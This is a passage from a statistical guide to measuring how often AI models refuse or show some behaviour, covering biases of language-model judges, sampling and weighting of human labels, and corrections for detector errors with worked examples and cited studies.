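Moral conflicts are harder to judge than most refusals, and the researchers balanced their sample across types of verdict, which probably gave them more borderline cases than usual. Some of the disagreement was random, because the models gave a different answer on 4% to 13% of cases when given the same prompt again. Labels for plain refusals are likely to be more stable. But an auditor who changes the judge's prompt between two datasets still cannot be sure that a difference in the rates comes from the data.

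Length and style also affect judges. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took answers that contained lists and padded them with a reworded copy of the list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in 9%. The lower rate for GPT-4, the stronger model, suggests that this weakness can shrink quickly. Picking the better answer is a different task from detecting refusals, but a judge could plausibly mistake a long, polite refusal full of general information for an answer.

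*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases of certainty or uncertainty to answers and found that judges, including GPT-4o, tended to give the uncertain versions lower scores even when the content was the same. Someone who uses a judge to study whether hedged answers are less accurate could therefore find a link that comes from the judge's scoring rather than from the answers.

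Judges may also favour text that they wrote. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found that models rated their own summaries above those written by other models and people. Training models to recognise their own writing better strengthened this preference. The preference is hard to separate from a real difference in quality, but its link with recognition suggests that quality isn't the whole explanation. If the same leniency applies to borderline refusals, a judge will undercount its own refusals and look more helpful than competing models. Using a judge from another developer reduces this risk.

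### Why majority voting only partly helps

Taking the majority label of several judges can reduce false alarms if the judges' mistakes are independent. Suppose three judges each wrongly flag 10% of non-refusals. At least two of them would then wrongly flag the same response for 2.8% of non-refusals, which would cut the false alarms in the running example from 9,500 to about 2,700.

But some responses confuse every judge. If 6% of non-refusals mislead all three judges and their other mistakes are independent, each judge still has a false positive rate of 10%, but the majority vote now has a rate of 6.5%, or about 6,200 false alarms. Adding more judges would never bring that rate below 6%. Running the same judge several times is limited in the same way, because repetition removes random variation but not a mistake that the judge makes every time.

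Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that language models often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. High agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right. The 60% figure doesn't carry over directly to yes-or-no labels, where two wrong judges always give the same answer. For those labels, an auditor needs to know how often the judges are wrong on the same texts, and can only find out by comparing their labels with human ones.

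Other voting rules reduce one kind of error but increase another. Tsirtsis and colleagues asked their refusal judge twice and counted a refusal if either reply was "yes". This catches more refusals but also produces more false alarms. For one model and task, however, the judge flagged only 0.07% of outputs, so at most 0.07% of outputs were false alarms.

### Measuring a judge's biases

Average accuracy doesn't reveal which features of a text lead a judge astray. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, propose a regression model for this in *Skewed Score*. It takes labels from people and from automatic graders, and estimates how the label depends on who gave it and on features of the text. For a yes-or-no label and a possible length bias, a simple version is

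log-odds of a flag = a + b × judge + c × long + d × (judge × long)

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of a flag and the chance of no flag. "Judge" is 1 for a label from the language model and 0 for one from a person, and "long" is 1 for long responses and 0 for short ones. The coefficient b measures how much more readily the judge flags short responses than people do. The coefficient c allows for a real difference in refusal rates between long and short responses. The coefficient d is the length bias, the extra gap between the judge and people on long responses.

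Suppose people flag 5% of both short and long responses, while the judge flags 6% of the short ones and 12% of the long ones. Then c is zero, because people flag both at the same rate. The judge's odds of flagging a short response are about 1.2 times those of people, and this ratio is about 2.1 times as large for long responses. Using this judge to compare a model that writes long responses with one that writes short responses would show a difference in refusal rates even if there were none.

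The auditor can test for self-preference by adding a term for whether the judge and the response come from the same model, and can also add terms for topic and style. The method is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient, and that range will be wide if there are few human labels. It can only find biases that the auditor included terms for. It also treats the human labels as the baseline, so it cannot detect a bias that people and the judge share.

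## Choosing which items people should label

An auditor needs human labels to learn how often a detector errs, but people can read only a small part of a large dataset. The way the auditor picks that part determines what can be estimated from the labels. Most examples below use the detector from the first table, which has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 14,000 of the 100,000 responses, including 4,500 of the 5,000 refusals.

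### Labelling only flagged items

Checking a random sample of the responses the detector flagged takes the least labeling work. If people read 280 of the 14,000 flagged responses, they should find about 90 refusals, a precision of 32%. Multiplying the flagged share of the dataset by this precision gives the share that are refusals the detector caught, 4.5%.

The true rate cannot be much lower than that, but it could be far higher. Nobody has read any of the 86,000 unflagged responses, which might contain 500 refusals or 20,000. These labels therefore cannot be used to estimate the detector's sensitivity or the true rate.

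### A simple random sample

In a simple random sample, every response has the same chance of selection. The share of sampled responses that people label as refusals estimates the true rate without any detector. Comparing these labels with a detector's flags also gives estimates of the detector's sensitivity, specificity and precision.

The drawback of a random sample is that it contains few cases of a rare behaviour. A random 500 responses would include about 25 refusals, which puts the true rate between about 3.4% and 7.3%. Only those 25 refusals can be used to estimate the classifier's sensitivity. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that finds 88% of the true cases in a labelled sample. The 95% interval for its sensitivity is 84% to 91% with 300 labelled cases, but 72% to 96% with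 30.

These are Wilson intervals. The textbook alternative, the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Anglin found it among the least accurate methods for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. For 3 refusals in 100 responses, the Wald interval runs from −0.3% to 6.3%, which includes impossible negative rates, while the Wilson interval runs from 1.0% to 8.5%. The midpoint of a Wilson interval is roughly the rate after adding two cases and two non-cases to the sample.

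### Sampling by detector output

An auditor can find more refusals by labelling a larger fraction of the flagged responses than of the unflagged ones. The labelled sample then contains too many refusals, but the auditor knows by how much. If a response had a 2% chance of selection, it stands for 50 responses in the dataset. This is the idea behind the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, in which each labelled case counts as one divided by its selection probability:

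estimated number of cases = sum of 1 / (selection probability) over the labelled cases

| | Responses | Labelled | Selection probability | Weight | Refusals found | Estimated refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14,000 | 280 | 2% | 50 | 90 | 4,500 |
| Not flagged | 86,000 | 344 | 0.4% | 250 | 2 | 500 |
| Total | 100,000 | 624 | | | 92 | 5,000 |

Without the weights, the estimated refusal rate would be 92 out of 624, or 14.7%. The error rates need the same weights. The detector flagged 90 of the 92 refusals that people found, an unweighted sensitivity of 98%. With the weights, its sensitivity is 4,500 out of 5,000, or 90%.

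A simple random sample would need about 1,700 labels to estimate the rate as precisely as these 624 do. The weak point of the estimate is the two refusals found among the unflagged responses, each of which counts as 250. If people had happened to find none there, the estimate would be 4.5%, and if they had found five, it would be 5.75%.

If the detector gives scores, the auditor can make the selection probability rise with the score. Every item needs some chance of selection, because weighting cannot make up for items that could never enter the sample. The auditor also has to know each selected item's probability of selection. The embedding search that von Recum and colleagues used to collect refusals meets neither requirement, so their collection cannot be reweighted to estimate how common refusals are.

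### How many items to label

The number of labels depends on how precise the estimate has to be. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives a formula which, for a simple random sample from a large population, comes to

n = 1.96² × (1 − θ) / (θ × ε²)

Here ε is the tolerable error as a fraction of the true rate, and the result holds with 95% confidence. For a true rate of 5% and an ε of 20% (an estimate between 4% and 6%), the auditor needs about 1,800 labels. For the same relative precision, a true rate of 1% needs about 9,500 labels and a rate of 0.1% needs about 96,000. All three samples would contain between 90 and 100 true cases, because relative precision at low rates depends mainly on the number of true cases in the sample.

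The formula needs a guess at the true rate, which can come from a small pilot sample. Stevenson also warns that software and papers often leave unclear whether a tolerable error is relative or absolute. For a rate of 5%, a relative error of 20% is one percentage point, while an absolute error of 20 points would make the estimate useless.

### Items from the same conversation

It is often convenient to pick conversations at random and label every response in them. But if a model refuses once in a conversation, it is more likely to refuse again, so the second label adds less information than the first. Stevenson gives the standard adjustment, called the design effect:

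D = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ

Here b is the number of items labelled per group, and ρ, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike items in the same group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than items from different groups, and 1 if they are all the same. Suppose people label 100 conversations of five responses each and ρ is 0.5. Then D is 3, and the 500 labels give about as much information as 167 independent ones. If each conversation is either all refusals or has none, ρ is 1 and the 500 labels give only as much information as 100 independent ones. Labelling one response from each of 500 conversations would avoid this loss.

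Separate conversations may also be related. In the largest group of conversations in *RAW* (2026), a study of refusals by deployed chatbots, 92.9% of the 36,410 conversations came from an internet address that appeared more than once. Users often resubmitted nearly identical prompts. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports standard errors with and without grouping the three answers in each conversation. Grouping increased most of the standard errors for mirroring the user.

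The usual standard errors that allow for grouping are too small when there are only a few groups, and evaluation sets often draw on only two to ten sources (*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, 2026). Anglin found that accurate intervals need both a smaller effective sample size and fewer degrees of freedom, and that the fewer degrees of freedom widen the intervals further.

This matters when the auditor samples whole groups or wants to draw conclusions about future users or other sources, but not when the auditor draws individual responses at random from the whole dataset and wants only that dataset's rate.

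### Splitting labels between cases and non-cases

Sometimes the auditor can choose how many true refusals and how many other responses go into a validation sample, for example by drawing from an older collection that people have already labelled. The refusals help estimate the classifier's sensitivity, and the other responses help estimate its specificity. Specificity matters more when refusals are rare.

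Lee and colleagues derived a rule for the split that gives the shortest confidence interval for the corrected rate:

non-cases / cases ≈ (1/p − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

With the error rates that Quan and colleagues measured, GPT-4o would flag 6.3% of the responses in the running example as refusals. Under the rule, the ratio of labels on unflagged responses to labels on flagged ones is about 6.3, so out of 500 labels, 68 should go to flagged responses and 432 to unflagged ones.

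The auditor does not know the error rates in advance, so Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten cases and ten non-cases. Such a small pilot can estimate the rates poorly. GPT-4o would probably make no mistakes on ten non-refusals, and the small-sample adjustment in their procedure would then put its false positive rate at 8%, over four times the measured rate. But errors like this have little effect on how well the split works. If GPT-4o also caught nine of the ten refusals, the rule would have people label 43 refusals and 457 non-refusals, which is almost as good as the split based on the measured rates.

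The rule uses the flagged share in place of the true rate, which assumes that sensitivity and specificity are close to 1. For the 90% detector, it gives 70 refusals and 430 others, while the full variance formula gives 25 and 475. The difference hardly matters because the standard error of the corrected rate is about 1.7 points with either split, compared with 2.3 points for 250 of each.

Auditors should not fill the quota of refusals only from responses the detector flagged, because its estimated sensitivity would then be 100%, regardless of how many refusals it missed.

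### When one item in a thousand is a case

Suppose 100 of the 100,000 responses are refusals, a true rate of 0.1%. A detector with 90% sensitivity and a false positive rate of 0.1% finds 90 of them and wrongly flags about 100 other responses. The measured rate is 0.19%, nearly double the true rate, even though the detector is right about 99.9% of the responses. If its sensitivity fell to 50%, the measured rate would still be 0.15%. When refusals are this rare, the measured rate depends mostly on the false positive rate.

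This example comes from the image-sharing platform Pinterest, which estimates every day what share of views went to content that breaks its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system, which had run for over a year. It draws a sample of posts each day, and a language-model judge labels them. The chance of drawing a post is proportional to

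weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from safety models that Pinterest already uses. It affects which posts enter the sample but not how they are labeled. The small constant ε gives every post some chance of selection. Pinterest sets ν and γ to 1, so doubling a post's views, or roughly doubling its score, doubles its chance of entering the sample.

To estimate the rate, the system divides each sampled post's views by its selection probability, then divides the total for violating posts by the total for all sampled posts. The views cancel, so each sampled post counts in inverse proportion to its score. A post with a score of 0.8 counts about one-eighth as much as a post with a score of 0.1. An auditor of training data could replace views with text length or the number of times a text is repeated in training.

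Sampling with the scores made the share of violating posts in the sample 6 to 11 times as high as sampling by views alone in three policy areas. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders cannot check them.

Relying too heavily on the scores makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels and violations in 0.5% of posts, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. This happened because a few low-scoring posts had such large weights that they dominated the estimate.

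Pinterest monitors this with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the 624 labels in the table above, it is about 450, yet those labels estimate the refusal rate about as precisely as 1,700 random ones would. The figures differ because the effective sample size reflects the precision lost to unequal weights but not the precision gained by finding more refusals. It also doesn't always fall when precision does. When Dobi and colleagues made the risk scores much less accurate in their simulation, the interval widened by 63% while the effective sample size barely changed. Pinterest therefore also tracks how many violations each sample contains.

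Weighting corrects for how the system chose the posts, but not for the judge's mistakes. Before Pinterest publishes a new metric, the judge's results have to come close enough to the majority label of three people. After that, people keep checking a random part of each day's sample. The checks need to come from that sample because the judge may err more on widely seen or high-risk posts, and a test set chosen for convenience would give the wrong error rates.

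Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It corrects for the judge's errors when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the gap between the judge and people approaches the smallest change the metric should detect. In the 0.19% example, the false positive rate is more than half the measured rate, so the correction would apply. It would also apply to GPT-4o in the running example, whose false positive rate of 1.9% is about 30% of its flagged share. The threshold of a tenth is a compromise, since about one flagged post in ten is still a false alarm at that point.

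### What a count of zero allows

If people label n random items and find no cases, the true rate θ is probably below 3/n. The chance of finding none is (1 − θ)^n, which falls to 5% when θ is about 3/n. Finding no refusals in 300 random responses therefore gives a 95% upper limit of 1% on the refusal rate, and finding none in 3,000 gives 0.1%.

Under the same rule, a detector for rare behaviour is hard to validate. When the measured rate is 0.1%, Pinterest leaves its correction off only if the false positive rate is below 0.01%. To be confident of that, people would have to check about 30,000 non-cases and find no false positives.

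Finding no cases in n labelled items is weak evidence about rates much lower than 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test of 520 prompts that produces no harmful responses. This result cuts the odds that the harm rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by a factor of almost 14. But it cuts the odds of 0.1% rather than 0.05% by a factor of only about 1.3, so it is weak evidence that a developer has halved a rate of 0.1%.

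The 3/n limit also assumes that whoever checks the items recognises every case. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a study reports none. If a detector with a known sensitivity flags nothing, the limit becomes 3 / (n × sensitivity). For 100 items, the limit is 3.3% at 90% sensitivity and 15% at 20% sensitivity. If the sensitivity could be close to zero, there is no useful limit.

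*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes such a case. An automatic gate passed or failed each test conversation with an AI agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. The gate failed none of 100 conversations, which at face value would suggest a defect rate below 3%, but people who read the conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects.

The gate could not have caught most defects, because it failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. A language-model judge recorded a suspected bug in 125 of one set of 220 conversations, but the gate did not use those results. The standard correction for detector errors cannot help either. It subtracts the expected false alarms from the flagged share, so if that share is zero, the corrected estimate can only be zero or less.

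Zhang and colleagues conclude that when the gate flags no defects, this sets no limit on the true defect rate unless people also label conversations. That is right for this gate, which caught 0 of 23 known defects, but a detector with a measured sensitivity well above zero would set a limit even if it flagged nothing. They deliberately included many difficult orders in their test conversations, so defects are probably rarer in real use. Human readers also miss defects. When two people separately labelled 80 of the conversations, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and most of their disagreements arose because one of them had overlooked a genuine defect.

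An auditor who wants to know whether a behaviour occurs at all can have people read the highest-scoring responses first. Veterinary epidemiologists use a similar approach when a country wants to show that its cattle are free of an infection. As Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) explain in a review of the available methods, officials usually choose a low prevalence, called the design prevalence, and calculate how likely the tests would be to find at least one infected animal if the infection were that common. They can raise this probability by testing the animals most at risk.

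### OpenAI's estimate of political bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. The company used one of its own models, GPT-5 thinking, to grade a representative sample of real responses.

The denominator is all responses, including recipes and computer code. If 1% of responses concerned politics, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. Someone who wants to know how ChatGPT handles political questions needs the rate among political responses.

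OpenAI would also have needed about 30,000 responses to put the flagged share below 0.01% with 95% confidence, even if the grader flagged none of them. The post does not give the sample size.

Missed cases are a bigger concern here than false alarms, which can only raise the flagged share, and that share was still below 0.01%. If the grader catches half of the biased responses, the true rate could be up to 0.02%, and if it catches a tenth, up to 0.1%. OpenAI used reference answers to check the grader's scores, but the post does not report the grader's sensitivity or what score counts as a sign of bias. That threshold matters because the grader scores bias from 0 to 1, and even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity, score above zero.

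A simple random sample would not be enough to measure the grader's sensitivity, because at a true rate of 0.01%, 100,000 responses would contain only about ten biased ones. OpenAI could instead label many political responses and a small share of the rest, including ones that the grader scored as unbiased, and weight each response by the inverse of its chance of selection.

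## Correcting the count with the detector's error rates

An auditor who has measured a detector's sensitivity and specificity can use them to estimate the true rate from the flagged share. In the running example, this correction changes both the phrase list's 6.4% and the fine-tuned judge's 16.3% to the true 5%. But the error rates come from only 200 labelled responses, so both corrected figures are too uncertain to rule out a dataset with no refusals.

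### The formula and its assumption

The correction starts from the straight-line formula for the flagged share:

p = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ

Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides and dividing by the slope gives the adjusted count, or Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator removes the flags the detector would produce in a dataset with no cases. Dividing by the slope, known as Youden's J, scales up the remainder. J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags cases and non-cases equally often.

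| | Phrase list | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share | 6.40% | 16.28% |
| False positive rate | 3.77% | 12.26% |
| Difference | 2.63% | 4.01% |
| J | 0.526 | 0.803 |
| Adjusted count | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The two detectors' results match exactly here because the example's flagged shares were computed from the same error rates. In a real audit, the results would differ.

The correction assumes that the detector's error rates are the same in the validation sample and the target dataset. *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) writes this as two equations, one for the share of true cases that the detector flags and one for the share of non-cases. The true rate can differ between the two, so a validation sample with 47% refusals can be used to correct the count for a dataset with 5%. If the phrase list's false positive rate in the dataset were 4.8% instead of the measured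 3.8%, its adjusted count would be 1.8 points too high.

### The margin of error

The formula has three inputs, and each comes with sampling error. Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of the result:

variance = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ ] / J²

Here n is the number of items the detector classified, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of non-cases and cases that people labelled. The first term is the uncertainty in the flagged share, the second the uncertainty in specificity, and the third the uncertainty in sensitivity. The variance formula assumes the validation sample is independent of the items being counted. With n = 100,000, m₀ = 106 and m₁ = 94, the terms are as follows.

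| | Phrase list | Fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged share (millionths) | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Specificity (millionths) | 309.2 | 916.1 |
| Sensitivity (millionths) | 6.5 | 1.8 |
| Sum (millionths) | 316.3 | 919.3 |
| Standard error (√sum / J) | 3.4 points | 3.8 points |
| 95% margin | ±6.6 points | ±7.4 points |

The interval runs from −1.6% to 11.6% for the phrase list and from −2.4% to 12.4% for the judge. For GPT-4o, which made only two false alarms in the same validation, the interval would be 5% ± 2.8 points.

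Uncertainty about specificity accounts for about 98% of the variance in the phrase list's corrected estimate and more than 99% of the variance in the judge's. The formula weights the specificity term by (1 − θ)² and the sensitivity term by θ², where θ is the true rate, so at a true rate of 5% the specificity term gets 361 times as much weight. If 47% of the responses were refusals, uncertainty about the phrase list's sensitivity would contribute six times as much variance as uncertainty about its specificity.

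*Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) shows how much a corrected estimate can depend on specificity. The study estimates a dollar total for administrative records that count as research, then recalculates it under different assumed error rates in its reference labels. With sensitivity held at 90%, the corrected total is $14.9 billion at 100% specificity, $13.0 billion at 98%, and $4.0 billion at 90%.

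### Weak detectors

Dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator. A one-point error becomes 1.2 points for the fine-tuned judge and 1.9 for the phrase list, and it would become 10 points for a detector with a J of 0.1.

Some language-model judges have a J close to zero on hard tasks. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large mark another model's answers to exam questions. Its J was 0.40 on mathematics but only 0.09 on biology, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25. Because that interval includes zero, the judge may be unable to tell right biology answers from wrong ones, in which case no formula can recover the true rate from its verdicts. Plain refusals are much easier to recognise than errors in biology, so a refusal detector this poor would be unusual. Fiedler recommends checking and reporting J before trusting any corrected figure.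 Prediction-powered inference, which combines the detector's output with a random labelled sample, loses precision more gradually than the error-rate correction as J falls.

A high J does not guarantee a narrow interval. The fine-tuned judge has a much higher J than the phrase list but a wider interval, because its false positive rate is higher and therefore harder to estimate precisely with 106 labels.

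### When the correction is not worth making

The adjusted count can be further from the truth than the raw count. Fiedler credits the epidemiologist Greiner with demonstrating this in 2003. In this example, the phrase list's raw count is off by 1.4 points, while its adjusted count has a standard error of 3.4 points, so the auditor would usually get closer to the truth by using the raw count. The correction greatly improves the fine-tuned judge's count, which is off by 11.3 points before adjustment.

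The auditor cannot use this comparison to choose, because it requires knowing the true rate. The usual margin of error for the raw count is also misleading, because it ignores the count's bias. If the corrected estimate has a very wide interval, there are too few labels for a precise estimate.

It may be better to spend the labels differently. Suppose people label a random sample of the dataset. The auditor can use those labels to correct the detector's count, or can ignore the detector and report the share of refusals among them. Lee and colleagues worked out which is more precise when the detector has read a very large number of items and its sensitivity and specificity both equal q. The correction wins only if

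θ(1 − θ) ≥ q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²

For a detector that is right 90% of the time on both classes, this means the true rate must be between 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 5%, q has to be about 96%. By the same calculation with unequal error rates, the phrase list and the fine-tuned judge would each need about 3.5 times as many labels as a plain human count to reach the same precision, while GPT-4o would need about 40% fewer than the human count.

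This comparison covers a single dataset. One validation sample can serve for many datasets if the detector's error rates are the same in all of them, while a human count has to be repeated for each one.

### An interval for small validation samples

The simple interval is unreliable when the detector makes few or no mistakes in validation. If the phrase list had flagged none of the 106 non-refusals, its estimated specificity would be 100%, and the variance formula would add no uncertainty for that estimate.

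Lang and Reiczigel proposed an adjusted interval in 2014, which Lee and colleagues use for language-model judges. The auditor adds one correct and one incorrect label to the counts behind each error rate, and about two flagged and two unflagged items to the main count. The auditor then recomputes the estimate and its variance from these counts, moves the interval's centre slightly to allow for uncertainty in the error rates, and cuts off any part of the interval below 0% or above 100%.

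For the phrase list, specificity becomes 103/108, or 95.4%, and sensitivity becomes 54/96, or 56.3%. The recomputed estimate is 3.4%, the shift moves the centre to 3.2%, and the interval is 0% to 10.7%. The interval is 0% to 11.2% for the fine-tuned judge and 0.4% to 7.4% for GPT-4o. All three centres are below 5%, mainly because one extra false alarm noticeably raises a low false positive rate.

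The method requires the number of labelled items behind each error rate, as *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* points out for antibody tests. If a paper reports a specificity of 96% but not the number of non-cases used to measure it, an auditor cannot calculate the interval.

Lee and colleagues tested the adjusted interval in a simulation, using a judge with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9. Each run had 1,000 test items and 200 labelled ones, split equally between cases and non-cases. They did 10,000 runs at each of 21 true rates from 0% to 100%. The adjusted interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time at every rate. The usual interval around the raw count almost never contained it, except at a few true rates near the point where the raw count is right.

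An interval can have good coverage and still be wide. With that judge and a true rate of 5%, the variance formula gives a margin of about ±15 points. Lee and colleagues also estimated how often users preferred each of six chatbots to its opponent, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the human votes as validation data. Their 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but averaged 18 to 27 points wide.

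### The bootstrap

An auditor can also find the interval with the bootstrap, by redrawing the data many times, repeating the whole calculation on each redrawn version and taking the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. The bootstrap suits datasets whose items come in groups, because the variance formula above does not account for grouping.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used this correction to estimate how often two reviewers of the same scientific paper make the same criticism. The researchers split the reviews of 82 papers into single criticisms, which gave 65,704 pairs, and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each pair was similar. On 164 pairs with expert-based labels, GPT-5.4 correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, giving a sensitivity of 87.1%, a specificity of 96.8% and a J of 0.84.

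In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew 82 papers at random with replacement and recalculated the flagged share from those papers' pairs. They also drew a new sensitivity and specificity, as if they had repeated the validation on another 70 similar and 94 dissimilar pairs, and used these to correct the share.

| Who made the two criticisms | Flagged as similar | Corrected | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
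| Two human reviewers | 6.0% | 3.4% | 0.0% to 7.7% |
| A human and an AI reviewer | 7.5% | 5.1% | 0.3% to 9.0% |
| Two different AI models | 20.7% | 20.9% | 16.2% to 25.4% |

The correction nearly halves the rate of similar pairs for human reviewers and barely changes it for AI reviewers. With these error rates, false positives and false negatives cancel when about 20% of pairs are similar, which is almost exactly the rate for AI reviewers. AI reviewers repeat each other far more than human reviewers do with or without the correction, and the correction widens the gap.

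The corrected rate for human reviewers depends heavily on the three false alarms the judge made in validation. The rate would be 5.7% if the judge had made one false alarm and 0.8% if it had made five. None of the validation pairs had two criticisms written by people. The researchers say the judge's error rates plausibly carry over to such pairs, but they haven't tested this.

Redrawing the error rates this way has the same weakness as the simple formula when the judge makes no mistakes in the validation. If it had labelled all 94 dissimilar pairs correctly, every round would have used a specificity of 100%. Adding one correct and one incorrect label to the validation counts first, as Lang and Reiczigel do, avoids this.

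### Estimates below 0% and above 100%

The corrected count is negative whenever the flagged share is lower than the measured false positive rate. This can happen by chance alone. Suppose the phrase list's long-run false positive rate is 3.8% and an auditor labels another 106 non-refusals. About 11% of the time, the list would wrongly flag seven or more of them, and the corrected count would be negative even if 5% of the dataset's responses were refusals. If only 1% were refusals, the corrected count would be negative 37% of the time.

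Very small validation samples make a corrected rate below zero likely. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether items recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the paper estimated specificity from three labelled items, so a single mistake by the judge would put the estimated false positive rate at 33%. Three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

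A negative estimate is harder to attribute to chance when the validation sample is large. It probably means the detector has a lower false-alarm rate in the dataset than it did in validation, so the correction subtracts too much. An estimate above 100% means the flagged share exceeds the measured sensitivity. If the phrase list flagged 60% of a dataset, the adjusted estimate would be 107%, which would suggest that the refusals there are more formulaic and easier to catch than in the validation sample.

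Forman limits the adjusted count to the possible range, and Kim and colleagues set negative results to zero. This clipping is reasonable for a final figure, but it turns estimates of −0.2% and −8% both into zero, when only the second is a sign that something is wrong. Clipping also biases averages. If an auditor used the phrase list on many datasets with no refusals, and validated it afresh each time, the unclipped estimates would average about zero and the clipped ones about 1.4%. It is therefore better to combine estimates before clipping them, and to report the unclipped value too.

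*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* examines an alternative, a Bayesian model, which keeps the estimate between 0% and 100% by starting from a prior distribution over possible rates. However, when the data cannot distinguish a rate of 0% from one of 3%, the estimate depends heavily on that prior.

### Support, oppose and neutral

A stance detector with three labels can confuse them in six ways, so one sensitivity and one specificity are not enough to describe its errors. The auditor needs a confusion matrix, which gives the share of each true class that receives each label. Here is an invented example.

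| | Truly support | Truly oppose | Truly neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled support | 80% | 10% | 6% |
| Labelled oppose | 5% | 70% | 2% |
| Labelled neutral | 15% | 20% | 92% |

Suppose the detector labels 13.8% of documents as support, 9.1% as oppose and 77.1% as neutral. Taken at face value, supporting documents outnumber opposing ones by about half. Each labelled share is a sum over the true classes, so with s, o and n for the true shares:

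0.138 = 0.80s + 0.10o + 0.06n

0.091 = 0.05s + 0.70o + 0.02n

0.771 = 0.15s + 0.20o + 0.92n

The true shares add up to 1, so the auditor can replace n with 1 − s − o. The first two equations become 0.078 = 0.74s + 0.04o and 0.071 = 0.03s + 0.68o. Their solution is s = 10% and o = 10%, which leaves 80% neutral. Support and opposition are equally common in the dataset, so the apparent lean towards support came from the detector's errors. For any number of classes, the auditor can recover the true shares by multiplying the labelled shares by the inverse of the confusion matrix.

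Correcting each class separately with the two-class formula, which treats the other two classes as one group of non-cases, can give wrong estimates when the mix of those two classes differs between the validation sample and the dataset. For example, the false positive rate for support is 10% for opposing documents and 6% for neutral ones, so the combined rate depends on the proportion of each. If the validation sample has equal numbers of each class, the corrected estimates are 8.1% support, 8.4% oppose and 80% neutral, which add up to only 96.5%. *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich, 2021) compared 24 methods on 40 datasets and found that handling classes one at a time was not competitive with methods that handle them together.

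For their four categories of similarity, Kim and colleagues took a shortcut: they corrected only the split between similar and dissimilar pairs and kept the judge's proportions within each side. In the stance example, this method would correctly estimate that 20% of documents take a side, but it would divide them into 12% support and 8% oppose, which still leans falsely toward support.

The full correction needs enough labels in every class. With 100 labelled documents in each class, the margins in this example would be about ±5 points for support, ±4 for opposition and ±7 for the difference between them. If the detector can hardly distinguish two of the classes, the matrix is almost impossible to invert reliably, just as the two-class formula fails when J is near zero.

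Some corrected shares may also be negative, and setting those to zero leaves a total above 100%. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) lists several repairs. One is to rescale the shares after setting the negative ones to zero. Another is to choose the valid set of shares whose predicted labels best match the observed ones. Schumacher and colleagues tested a version of the second repair that uses classifier scores, and it was among the best methods for more than two classes. Estimates for more than two classes were still generally less accurate than estimates for two.

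### Choosing the threshold

A detector that gives scores has a different sensitivity and specificity at every threshold. If the error rates are known exactly, the corrected rate should be the same at any threshold, but its margin of error varies, so the auditor can choose the threshold that makes the correction most stable. The table shows three thresholds for an invented detector, with a true rate of 5% and with 100 labelled refusals and 500 labelled non-refusals.

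| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 85% | 0.80 | ±3.7 points |
| Middle | 85% | 94% | 0.79 | ±2.5 points |
| High | 50% | 99.5% | 0.495 | ±1.5 points |

The highest threshold misses half of the refusals but gives the narrowest margin of error, because its specificity is very high and the correction can account for a known share of missed cases.

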